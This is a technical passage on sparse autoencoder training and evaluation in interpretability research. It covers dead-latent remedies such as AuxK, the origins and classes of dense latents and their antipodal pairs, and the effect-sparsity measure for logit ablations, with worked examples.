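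The other measure is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It flags a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without a firing. On each token it takes the dead latents with the highest values, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct what the main SAE missed:

$$\hat{e} = W_{dec}\, z_{dead}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{total} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32} \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2.$$

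Here $z_{dead}$ contains the activations of the selected dead latents and zeros elsewhere. Since these latents are selected only from among the dead ones, some dead latents always get a gradient, which trains them to reconstruct the part of the activation that the live latents miss. The small coefficient keeps the auxiliary loss from interfering with the main reconstruction loss. AuxK reuses the encoder's output, so it adds only about 10% more computation.

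Simon and colleagues found that AuxK, unlike ghost gradients, gives no gradient to latents whose pre-activations are negative on every token, because it applies a ReLU before reconstructing the error. In experiments with synthetic activations, latents that were dead only because they were never in the top k revived within about 200,000 steps, with or without AuxK. Latents that the mean had pushed below zero revived only as $b_{pre}$ slowly approached the mean. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. AuxK helped at moderate $\gamma$, mostly by keeping additional latents from falling below zero.

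The more direct remedy is to set $b_{pre}$ to the centre of the activations at the start, as Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both did. This reduced the initial share of dead latents from 83% to almost zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It failed on one genomic model, Evo1, where four of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance and few latents can enter the top *k*. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction fixed the problem on Evo1.

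### Dead counts at scale

Larger dictionaries tend to have more dead latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a recipe that had left fewer than 1% of latents dead in earlier work. At the largest sizes, it left a higher share dead.

More recent recipes mostly keep AuxK or try to make it unnecessary. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the outputs of a model's neuron layers from their inputs. Their TopK versions use AuxK with the original coefficient of 1/32. They start with ten times the final number of active latents and reduce that number over the first quarter of training. For comparison, they also trained a JumpReLU version with an auxiliary loss from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). *Explanations that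 Transfer* (2026) applies AuxK to SAEs for text embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole passage) in a medical search system.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) constrain the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions, $w_i \cdot d_i$, to equal one throughout training, without needing an auxiliary loss. The value comes from the case where a single latent reconstructs an input perfectly, so that $x = (w \cdot x)\,d$. Taking the inner product of both sides with $w$ gives $w \cdot d = 1$. In effect, the constraint keeps some of the benefit of tied initialisation for the whole run, because the encoder keeps a component along the decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that this inner product, together with the bias and the firing frequency, separated ultra-rare latents from the others.

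| Model and dictionary | Remedy | Dead latents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 2 million | None | Up to 90% | Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-4, 16 million | Tied initialisation, AuxK | 7% | Gao and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1 million | Gradual penalty | 2% | Templeton and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 4 million | Gradual penalty | 35% | Templeton and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million | Gradual penalty | 65% | Templeton and colleagues |
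| Gemini embeddings, 9,216, *k* = 64 | None | 29% | *Explanations that Transfer* |
| Gemini embeddings, 9,216, *k* = 64 | AuxK | 0.4% | *Explanations that Transfer* |
| Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 | None | About 20% | Brzozowski and Chung |
| Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 | Encoder constraint | Near zero | Brzozowski and Chung |
| Qwen3-8B, 32,768 per layer, TopK | AuxK | 3.0–3.2% | Zhuo and colleagues |
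| Qwen3-8B, 32,768 per layer, JumpReLU | Anthropic's 2025 loss | 41.2% | Zhuo and colleagues |

These rows are only roughly comparable because the windows for calling a latent dead differ and every figure has sampling error. Some figures also vary a lot between runs. For example, the 0.4% in the table is an average of 38 dead latents over three seeds, with a confidence interval of plus or minus 116. Even so, the best current recipes leave at most a few percent dead, at least in dictionaries of moderate size. The JumpReLU result shows that an auxiliary loss doesn't guarantee this. Zhuo and colleagues found that many latents died if the penalty reduced the number of active latents too quickly, and that avoiding this took repeated training runs.

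A dictionary with a larger share of dead latents can still have more live ones. About 12 million latents were alive in Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, more than four times as many as in the 4-million-latent dictionary, where 35% were dead. If the dead share had stayed at 35% in the larger dictionary, the number of live latents would have grown by a little more than twice as much.

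### Interpretable, or merely alive

There is little evidence on whether remedies that reduce the number of dead latents produce interpretable latents or only latents that fire. Bricken and colleagues reported that resampling increased the number of "likely-interpretable" latents, by which they meant latents in the higher-frequency cluster. They inferred interpretability from frequency, so the result cannot show that frequency predicts interpretability. Anthropic reported that SAEs trained with ghost gradients did at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live latents, but gave no interpretability scores.

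Some revived latents still fire very rarely. In the synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, two variants of TopK had more dead latents at an L0 of 15, even with an auxiliary loss. Many of these latents did fire, but far less often than once per window. The auxiliary loss kept them firing occasionally but did not make them useful, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the SAEs had settled into poor solutions.

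The results of Brzozowski and Chung are more encouraging but indirect. In ordinary SAEs, the inner product is near one for many latents and near zero for a sizeable group. Its correlation with automated interpretability scores is only 0.32, so forcing it to equal one may not make a latent interpretable. They also tested whether removing a few latents could delete an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier that predicts professions. On Pythia-160M, the constrained SAEs did better at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training was slightly better at an L0 of 110 or below, even though it left more latents dead.

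Other latents only seem to be dead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) examines 1,850 latents from Gemma 2 2B SAEs that Neuronpedia listed as dead. The researchers described each latent by its effect on the model's output, which doesn't require it to fire on any text, and generated prompts to match the description. Among the residual-stream latents, 62% fired on at least one of their prompts, as did 9.1% of those from the neuron layers. Many had clear meanings. The test is easy to pass, since one firing on any of the tailored prompts is enough, but a latent that died early would probably have kept a roughly random decoder direction, with no sensible effect to describe. Many of the residual-stream latents had therefore probably learned something during training but didn't fire on the sampled text.

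None of this work compares the interpretability of latents that died and came back with that of latents that never died. A simple experiment would record which latents resampling or AuxK has acted on, then score both groups at the end of training. Until someone does this, a dead count near zero shows that the remedy worked as an optimisation method, but not what the additional latents represent.

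### What a dead count supports

The firmest conclusion from a high dead count is that the SAE has wasted capacity. It has fewer directions to work with than its width suggests, and most of the computation used on dead latents is wasted. Reconstruction is usually worse as well. Gao and colleagues found substantially higher error when they left dead latents untreated. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiment, the JumpReLU version left 32% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27–28% for the TopK versions that selected latents token by token, although it used a quarter more latents per token. Dead latents may not explain all of that gap, since the activation functions also differed.

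Drawing conclusions about the live latents is much harder. Probably the best-known latent, which responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the SAE in which 65% of latents were dead. Templeton and colleagues chose it because it was easy to interpret, so it is no guide to the average latent. But it shows that a dictionary in which most latents are dead can still contain very specific live ones.

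A dictionary with fewer dead latents can also be worse. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues normalised each activation vector instead of subtracting the mean. This reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 20%, but the SAE matched fewer known biological concepts.

Subtracting the mean improved the live latents. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents matched 100 of 187 concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 matched only 73. If about three-quarters of the larger dictionary was dead, as in the main ESM3 run, both SAEs had around 2,000 working latents, so lost capacity cannot explain the difference. More likely, the large mean harmed both the live and dead latents, silencing some and making others fire on almost everything. In such cases, a high dead count is a useful warning about the live latents because the same cause affects both. One can check for a large mean by computing $\gamma$ from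 the activations before training an SAE.

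## Whether dense latents are artifacts or signals

Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are at the right-hand end of the histogram. An SAE should describe each activation with a few specific latents, but a latent that fires on a third of all tokens is not very specific. Researchers have explained dense latents in two ways. One view is that they are artifacts, either noise or the result of training that settled on a poor solution. The other is that the model carries some information on nearly every token, such as its position in the text, and the SAE has to represent this information to reconstruct the activations.

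For a while, researchers usually regarded dense latents as artifacts. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that it had often assumed they were uninterpretable noise or background activation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues treated them as a defect that ordinary averages of interpretability scores fail to penalise. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposed a training penalty against them, but a commenter objected that they might be basis directions for dense subspaces. In that case, splitting them into latents that fire less often could improve interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features.

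The number of dense latents measures a fault of training if those latents are artifacts. But if they are signals, a dictionary without any dense latents may have missed those signals or spread them over many latents that fire less often.

### Early evidence from GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues manually examined the densest latents in several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, trained with different widths and other settings, and repeatedly found the same ones. The two densest were always the position latents described earlier, and the third densest was the first-position latent. Another, active on about 20% of tokens, fired most strongly on repetitive text such as series of dates, chapter numbers and chess notation, but its weaker activations usually looked unrelated to repetition.

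The ten densest latents often included pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity close to −1. The first-position latent and the repetition latent always seemed to have such an opposite, and the less dense latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these pairs resulted from a failure of optimisation, in which the denser latent sometimes fired by mistake and its opposite cancelled the error.

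They also found SAEs whose latents were generally dense. An SAE can learn the *k* directions that explain the most variance, as principal component analysis does, and this strategy becomes competitive as *k* approaches the number of dimensions, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. Because latents cannot be negative, each principal direction needs two latents, one for each sign, and one of them is active on almost any token. With *k* = 512, an SAE could therefore use 1,024 latents that each fire on about half of all tokens.

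Gao and colleagues looked for such solutions by averaging the firing frequencies of the 768 densest latents and dividing by L0. Multiplying the result by 768 gives the share of all firings that come from those latents. Dense solutions began to appear around *k* = 256 and were clear at *k* = 512, where reconstruction error barely depended on width, ablations no longer had sparse effects, and the latents seemed noticeably less interpretable. Yet explanations based on token patterns scored well for the dictionary with 2,048 latents, because when a latent fires on nearly any text, a pattern that matches nearly any text usually predicts its firing correctly.

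Setting *k* this high causes the density. That is a good reason to avoid such a high *k*, but it does little to explain the few dense latents in an SAE with *k* = 32, where a compact description was available and most of the dictionary became sparse.

### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested the artifact view directly. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, using a billion tokens of web text. They then found the subspace that the dense latents span and removed it from the activations. If the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis for that subspace, each activation becomes

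$$x' = x - UU^\top x,$$

which has no component left along any dense latent's direction. They trained a new SAE on these activations. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE on what remained. They did all this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

The new SAE developed very few dense latents at either width, while the control SAE still had many. If the training procedure alone caused density, the new SAE should have developed dense latents along other directions. The original dense latents were not a sign of unfinished training either, since their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

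This is the best evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but it has two limits. The control removed the same number of latents without matching the variance they carried, and a direction used on a third of tokens normally carries much more variance than one used on a thousandth. A control matched for variance would show whether the SAE makes latents dense because a direction is constantly in use or only because it carries a lot of variance. The experiment also covers only one layer, and the last layer of Gemma 2 2B has more dense latents, and different kinds of them, than the middle layers.

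### Why dense latents come in pairs

Sun and colleagues found the same opposite latents that Gao and colleagues had noticed, and measured how common they were. For each latent they computed an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\big(w_i, w_j\big)\cdot\cos\big(d_i, d_j\big),$$

where $w$ stands for encoder directions and $d$ for decoder directions. If another latent has an encoder similarity of −0.95 and a decoder similarity of −0.97, the score is 0.92. Two near-copies of the same latent would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues checked that scores approached 1 only where both similarities were close to −1. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and for both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

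The likely reason is that latents cannot be negative. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out when a pair of opposite latents is the best solution. Suppose a quantity $x$ varies along a line, and an SAE with an L1 penalty reconstructs it almost exactly. The SAE's bias sets a starting point $b$ on the line. A single latent can only add in one direction, so $b$ has to be at one end of the range, and the average activation is the average distance from that end. With two opposite latents, $b$ can be anywhere, and the average activation is $E|x - b|$, which is smallest when $b$ is the median.

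If position in the text is scaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, a single latent has an average activation of 0.5 and a pair has a total of 0.25, which halves the penalty. But if a quantity is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, as sparse features are, the median is the minimum and the second latent never fires. This gives Dorrell's threshold, where a variable gets one latent if it is active less than half the time and an opposite pair if it is active more often. Because the median divides the tokens in two, neither member of a pair should fire on more than half of them. Dorrell also proved that two latents are enough even when some values form an outlying clump that might seem to need its own latent.

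The proof covers one-dimensional data, an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder. TopK has no L1 penalty, but a pair of latents can still be useful there, because neither needs to fire near the median and another latent can then take one of the k active places. The position latents in GPT-2 small are at least consistent with this. Gao and colleagues thought that TopK was suppressing these latents' weaker activations. The two latents fire on 40% and 35% of tokens, so at least a quarter of tokens activate neither.

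Measuring whether paired latents fire on the same token can distinguish between the two accounts of opposite latents. One latent can cancel another's mistakes only if both fire on the same token, whereas two halves of one variable never fire together. An earlier workshop paper by Sun and colleagues, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reported that paired latents never did, which rules out cancellation at least for the SAEs in that study. The paired latents represent a real line in the model, although the SAE imposes the split into two dictionary entries.

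Some newer designs eliminate the pairs by allowing negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the *k* latents with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both male and female, for example. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) introduced a signed version of the Gated SAE and tested it at three sites in each of two models. With half as many latents as an ordinary Gated SAE, the signed version reconstructed the activations at least as well at three of the six sites, and its $R^2$ was at most 0.025 lower at the others.

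The two sides of such a latent rarely have opposite meanings. In a blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues seldom found an opposition that anyone could name, in either their own SAEs or the comparison SAEs. The audit was not limited to dense latents, but it suggests that negating the label of one member of a pair is an unreliable way to label the other.

Opposite directions can belong to two unrelated features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small network with known features that stores some pairs of them in exactly opposite directions along one line. In one case, the SAE learned a single latent for the line, and it fired on every sample of one feature and on none of the other. Sharing a line works best for rare features, which are seldom active together, so it is a less likely explanation for two latents that each fire on a third of tokens.

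### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues next asked what the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B represent. They took the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer and used automatic tests to sort the dense latents into six classes.

| Class | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position mostly before layer 10; position in the whole text at all depths |
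| Context-binding | Steering changes the topic in the predicted direction in over 75% of the cases where it changes it | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies in the ten directions with least effect on the logits | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90% of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens begin with the same character | Dense only in the last layer |
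| Meaningful-word | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (guessing gives 0.5) | Early layers |
| PCA | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first principal component | Usually one antipodal pair |

The position latents are the easiest to accept as signals. To predict a full stop, a model needs information about its position in the sentence at every token. The latents for paragraph position were also unaffected by extra newlines that Sun and colleagues added for formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks rather than just newline characters. The meaningful-word latents are nearly as easy to accept. They distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in", many with an AUC of about 0.8.

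**Context-binding latents** often stay active until the topic changes, but what they fire on differs from one text to the next. In one text, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues had the model continue such texts while they pushed the activation towards one latent or the other. A language model then judged which latent's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs with the best results, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when it was given passages from the same text, and in 53–80% when it was given passages from other texts.

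Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers that hold whichever topic is current. If so, no single label could describe one of these latents, even if it were well understood. They concede that the latents might instead represent some general property that is hard to put into words.

**Nullspace latents** have the most convincing mechanism. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final activation into logits, almost ignores some directions, and yet those directions hold a large part of the activation's length. They can still affect the output, because the model normalises the activation first. Leaving out a learned rescaling,

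$$\text{logits} = W_U^\top\, \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)},$$

where $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $x$. Adding length in an ignored direction increases the denominator, so all the logits shrink towards zero and the probabilities become more even. If a model prefers one of two tokens by a logit difference of 2, it gives that token a probability of 88%. If the denominator doubles, the difference falls to 1 and the probability to 73%. The model can therefore become less certain without changing which token it prefers.

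In the last layer, only 0.4% of latents passed the nullspace test, but three-quarters of these were dense, making up 40% of the layer's dense latents. Sun and colleagues held the activation's component along each of these latents' decoder directions constant and measured the entropy of the model's predictions. Some of these ablations changed the entropy much more than ablations of 50 randomly chosen latents. Latent 14325 stood out, and the combined activation of this latent and its opposite closely followed the entropy from token to token. The effect of ablating it was much smaller when they froze $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ at its original value, as it should be if the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence through normalisation.

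Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues could only speculate about what those latents did.

The alphabet latents suggest that a dense latent need not differ in kind from a sparse one. In the last layer, 114 latents promoted or suppressed tokens with a particular first letter, and only 21 of them were dense. The latent for tokens beginning with R fires on 16% of tokens, while one for tokens beginning with "br" fires on 0.6%. Both affect tokens according to how they begin, but more words begin with R than with "br". The 21 dense alphabet latents made up 20% of the layer's dense latents, which therefore numbered about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary.

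The PCA latents have no clear meaning, although their direction is clear. One pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, and changing the width or L0 did not remove the pair. A related workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, also found that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. Sun and colleagues found this only partly true, since most dense latents had little of their length even in the first five principal components.

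The number of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues also compared the dense subspaces of different layers by the angles between them. Layers 0–4 share one subspace and layers 10–22 another, and the last few layers differ from both. The subspaces of non-dense latents hardly overlapped between layers. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because they drew 100 non-dense latents at random from each layer, and two such draws would have hardly any latents in common even within a single layer. But the three groups of layers fit the classes of dense latents well, with position and word class early, topics in the middle and control of the output at the end.

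Sun and colleagues report that these explanations cover less than half of the dense latents. The share would be smaller if a latent counted as explained only when a person could tell from the text when it will fire, since the nullspace and PCA latents are hard to interpret in that way.

### From dense directions to meaningful latents

The retraining experiment shows that density comes from the activations. Some dense latents could still be meaningless, for several reasons.

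The simplest explanation is that a dense latent represents a large constant. In their workshop paper, Sun and colleagues found that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector. A latent in that direction may mostly correct the bias, and this correction is much the same on every token, so it carries little information about the text. As the previous section explained, a large mean activation can make a latent fire on almost everything. Removing the latent's direction also removes the mean along it, so the retrained SAE would not need such a latent, whether it had represented a constant or a real signal.

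A dense latent may also combine many sparse features. Suppose that 1,000 unrelated features, each active on 0.1% of tokens, all have a small component along one direction. At least one of them would be active on $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, of tokens. A latent that detected this shared component would be dense, would disappear after the ablation, and would fire on unrelated text. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such noisy mixtures, and say that telling them apart from truly dense features is an open problem.

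Even where the signals are real, the individual latents may not match them. The workshop paper found that SAEs trained from different random seeds had nearly the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. There is a simple reason to expect this. If $x = Dz$, then for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$x = (DR^{-1})(Rz),$$

so a different dictionary with different activations reconstructs $x$ equally well. Sparsity usually settles the choice. If most entries of $z$ are zero, mixing them produces more nonzero entries, and the SAE pays for each one. But if a group of variables is nonzero on nearly every token, mixing them costs little or nothing. Training then settles on one mixture or another depending on the seed. One of the classes shows signs of this: many latents that correlate with sentence position correlate with paragraph position as well, and Sun and colleagues suggest that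 such latents may be combinations of the two.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds, and counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if the two had a latent with decoder directions whose cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 10% of latents reappeared in almost no other run, yet together they spanned much the same subspace every time. The researchers then built synthetic data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Latents for the other 20 matched across seeds only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was recoverable.

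Their unstable latents were mostly rare, with an average frequency of 0.18% compared with 0.44% for stable latents, so the result does not replicate the finding about dense latents. It does show that crowding a group of features into few dimensions is enough to cause the same instability. For dense latents, it may be safest to interpret the subspace, and a label on a single latent may be valid only for one training run.

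### Dense features without pairs

Anthropic's April 2025 notes describe the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary of 30 million features that predicts the outputs of a Claude model's neuron layers instead of reconstructing an activation. Anthropic's researchers found plausible interpretations for six of the ten. Most of these had to do with tokenisation or grammar: content words, newlines, commas, tokens unlikely to end a sentence, and tokens that might end a sentence or clause.

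Six out of ten is a higher share than Sun and colleagues interpreted, but the sample is tiny, and the researchers judged their own interpretations in notes they presented as informal. With 30 million features available, they had expected dense features to split into sparser ones, and they were surprised that these ten had not. This made them suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. Dorrell's result weakens this inference, at least for SAEs, because a quantity that varies along one line never needs more than two latents, whether or not it is interpretable.

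The ten features did not form antipodal pairs. The two with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for tokens that might, had a similarity of only −0.14. The features for content words, newlines and commas were fairly similar to one another, at about 0.5. This does not contradict the findings for SAEs, because an SAE needs separate directions to reproduce a quantity above and below its median. A transcoder's decoder directions describe what the neuron layers add in response to a condition, and the responses to opposite conditions need not be opposite. Pairing therefore results from how SAEs represent dense signals, but dense features occur in both SAEs and transcoders.

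None of the 2026 studies described here repeats the retraining experiment. Dorrell's theory supports Sun and colleagues' account of the origin of the pairs, and Gerasimov and colleagues offer a mechanism for the unstable latents, but neither tests whether more of the dense latents in a language model have a meaning. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a discouraging result in SAEs for the protein model Boltz-1, where almost no latent in a high-frequency band was crisply interpretable.

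### Checking a single dense latent

Someone who finds a dense latent in a new SAE can run four checks. The first two require neither further training nor intervention on the model.

To test whether a latent tracks position, one can project the activations onto its decoder direction and compute the projection's rank correlation with the distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last full stop. Sun and colleagues used the projection rather than the latent's own activation because the direction may encode position even where the latent is below its threshold. With millions of tokens, almost any correlation is statistically significant, so the test should rely on its size, and their cutoff of 0.4 is a reasonable start. Plotting the average projection against position also helps, because a latent that responds only to the first of 1,024 tokens has a correlation close to zero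 but is easy to see in the plot.

One can test for an antipodal partner by computing $s_i$ and, if it is above about 0.9, counting how often the two latents fire together. Two independent latents that fire on 40% and 35% of tokens would fire together on 14%. If the two never fire together, they probably represent opposite directions along one line, and it makes sense to subtract one activation from the other and study the result as a single signed variable. An automatic explanation of either latent alone would describe only half of that variable. If they often fire together, the cancellation that Gao and colleagues suspected becomes plausible.

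**Stability across seeds.** Train at least one more SAE from a different seed and look for the most similar decoder direction. The cutoff of 0.7 is lenient, since it allows half of the squared length to lie elsewhere. If there is no match, measure how much of the direction lies in the subspace of the second SAE's dense latents:

$$r = \lVert U^\top d_i \rVert^2,$$

where $U$ is an orthonormal basis for that subspace and $d_i$ has length one. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would have an $r$ of at most about 0.05 for a subspace of 105 latents. A latent with no match but an $r$ near 1 is probably one of many possible mixtures, and any label for it should describe the subspace. A match doesn't rule out a systematic fault of training, as the ultra-rare latents showed.

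Testing a dense latent's effect on entropy is most useful in the last layers, and for latents whose activating text makes no sense. The test sets the component along the decoder direction to a constant, measures the change in the entropy of the predictions, and repeats this with the final normalisation frozen. If the effect mostly disappears when the normalisation is frozen, this suggests that the latent regulates confidence in the way Sun and colleagues found. If the effect remains, the latent is acting on the logits more directly, and the next step is to look at the tokens it promotes. Other dense latents are a stricter control than random ones, because the directions of rare latents usually carry little variance, so removing them would change little anyway.

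"Unexplained" is a more accurate label than "noise" for a latent that fails all four checks. The latent could be a noisy mixture, but nobody has explained most of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, and it could be one of those.

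## Measuring how many logits one latent changes

Effect sparsity estimates how many logits change when a latent is ablated. Unlike counting how often a latent fires, this requires intervening on the model, as does testing a dense latent's effect on entropy. Gao and colleagues proposed the measure after noticing that the effects of their ablations often made sense. For example, one latent in their GPT-2 small SAEs fires inside quotation marks, especially nested ones, and promotes tokens that close the quotation, including tokens that close both pairs at once. Only a handful of the model's 50,257 tokens can close a quotation. If their hypothesis of sparse computation is right, most ablations should have similarly narrow effects.

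### The procedure

The measurement starts from a text and one token position in it.

1. Run the model and record its logits at that position and the positions after it, $T$ positions in all. Gao and colleagues used $T = 16$.
2. Choose a latent that is active at the starting position, set its activation there to zero, and run the rest of the model again.
3. Subtract the old logits from the new ones. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this gives $V$ differences at each of the $T$ positions.
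4. At each position, subtract the median difference from all $V$ differences.
5. Join the results into one vector $\Delta$ of $VT$ numbers and compute

$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert_1}{\lVert \Delta \rVert_2}\right)^2 .$$

A smaller value means a sparser effect. The same steps then apply to the other latents active at that token, and to other tokens.

Ablating one latent at one token ensures that every change has a single cause. Logits at earlier positions cannot change, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, but the attention layers above the SAE can carry a latent's contribution to later positions. Such delayed effects are common. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines 548 latent-task pairs in which zeroing the latent had a non-negligible effect on the final prediction. In 213 of them, the latent never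 fired at the final token, so the effect must have come from earlier positions. Measuring logits only at the ablated token would miss effects like these.

The median subtraction is there because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding a constant $c$ to all of them leaves every probability unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{l_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{l_j + c}} = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

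Without the correction, an ablation that raised every logit by 1 would look as diffuse as possible, even though it would not change the predictions. The size of such a shift can differ between positions, so each position needs its own median.

In the last step, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Doubling every change doubles both norms, so the ratio of L1 to L2 depends only on how the total change is distributed. Gao and colleagues describe the square of this ratio as an effective number of affected tokens. Dividing it by $VT$ gives a fraction, which makes it easier to compare models with different vocabularies and window lengths.

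### Worked examples

Suppose that $m$ entries change by the same amount $c$ and the rest do not change at all. The L1 norm is $mc$ and the L2 norm is $c\sqrt{m}$, so

$$\left(\frac{mc}{c\sqrt{m}}\right)^2 = m,$$

and the effective number is exactly the number of entries that changed.

An ablation whose effect has no structure, and so resembles random noise, should give a value of about 64%. The average absolute value of a mean-zero Gaussian variable with standard deviation $s$ is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. For $N$ such changes, the L1 norm is therefore about $Ns\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and the L2 norm is about $s\sqrt{N}$. The squared ratio of the two is $2N/\pi$, or about 64% of the $N$ entries.

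Suppose there are ten logits at one position, and a latent changes one by 4, another by 2 and the rest by 0. The L1 norm of the changes is 6 and the squared L2 norm is 16 + 4 = 20. The effective number of changed logits is 6²/20 = 1.8, or 18% of the ten. It is slightly less than 2 because the two changes are unequal.

This case also shows why the correction uses the median instead of the mean. The median change is zero, so subtracting it does nothing. The mean is 0.6, and subtracting it would leave changes of 3.4, 1.4 and eight of −0.6. The result would be 56%, even though the ablation changed only two of the ten logits.

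A real vocabulary is much larger, and this exposes a weakness. Suppose that one logit out of 50,000 changes by 4 and all the others change by 0.01, half of them up and half down. The L1 norm is 4 + 500 = 504 and the squared L2 norm is 16 + 5 = 21, so the effective number is

$$\frac{504^2}{21} \approx 12{,}100,$$

or 24% of the vocabulary. The large change multiplies one token's odds by about 55, whereas each small change alters a token's odds by 1%. Most people would say that this latent affects one token. The faint background makes up only a quarter of the squared change, but it makes up 99% of the absolute change, which is what the L1 norm adds up. With a background of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the result would be 0.4%.

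Ablating a latent in a real model nearly always causes small changes in logits it doesn't target, because the removed vector passes through several nonlinear layers and a final normalisation that affects every logit. A high value can therefore come from a latent with many real targets or from one with a single target and small changes elsewhere.

### Results for GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues applied the measure to TopK SAEs of various widths and values of *k*, trained on the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The latents scored 10–14%. For comparison, they also ablated single channels of the residual stream, each of which is one of the 768 numbers in the vector. The channels scored 60%, close to the value for random noise.

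The gap is large, but 10–14% is sparse only by comparison. It corresponds to an effective 5,000 to 7,000 of the 50,257 tokens at each position, far more than the handful that close a quotation. An ablation need not noticeably change the probabilities of thousands of tokens to produce this figure. At one position, 6,000 equal logit changes with the rest at zero give 12%, but so does a change of 4 in one logit and 0.0065 in each of the others.

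The effect could also be limited to a few positions instead of a few logits. If an ablation added random noise to every logit at three of the 16 positions and did nothing at the other 13, the result would be 3/16 of 64%, again 12%. The comparison with residual channels has the same ambiguity. If a channel's effect on the logits at each position is roughly Gaussian, the result can reach 60% over the whole window only if the effect is about equally large at all 16 positions. Some of the gap between channels and latents may therefore come from differences in how long their effects last. Reporting the result for each position separately would settle this without additional model runs.

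Residual channels are also a weak control. There is little reason to expect a single coordinate to have a specific role in the model, so almost any direction learned from data might do better. A harder test would use the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues whose decoder directions stay close to their random starting values, or random directions scaled to remove as much of the activation as the latents do. Gao and colleagues reported neither comparison. Their result shows that SAE latents have more concentrated effects than coordinates, but not how much of this comes from finding the right directions.

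Effects generally became sparser as the dictionary widened. They also became sparser as *k* rose, although explanations based on token patterns got worse. One likely reason for the sparser effects is that a single latent at small *k* combines effects that are split among several latents at larger *k*, so it changes the logits of more tokens. The trend with *k* reversed at *k* = 512, where the SAEs had switched to dense solutions. All these differences were within a few percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between the SAEs and the channels.

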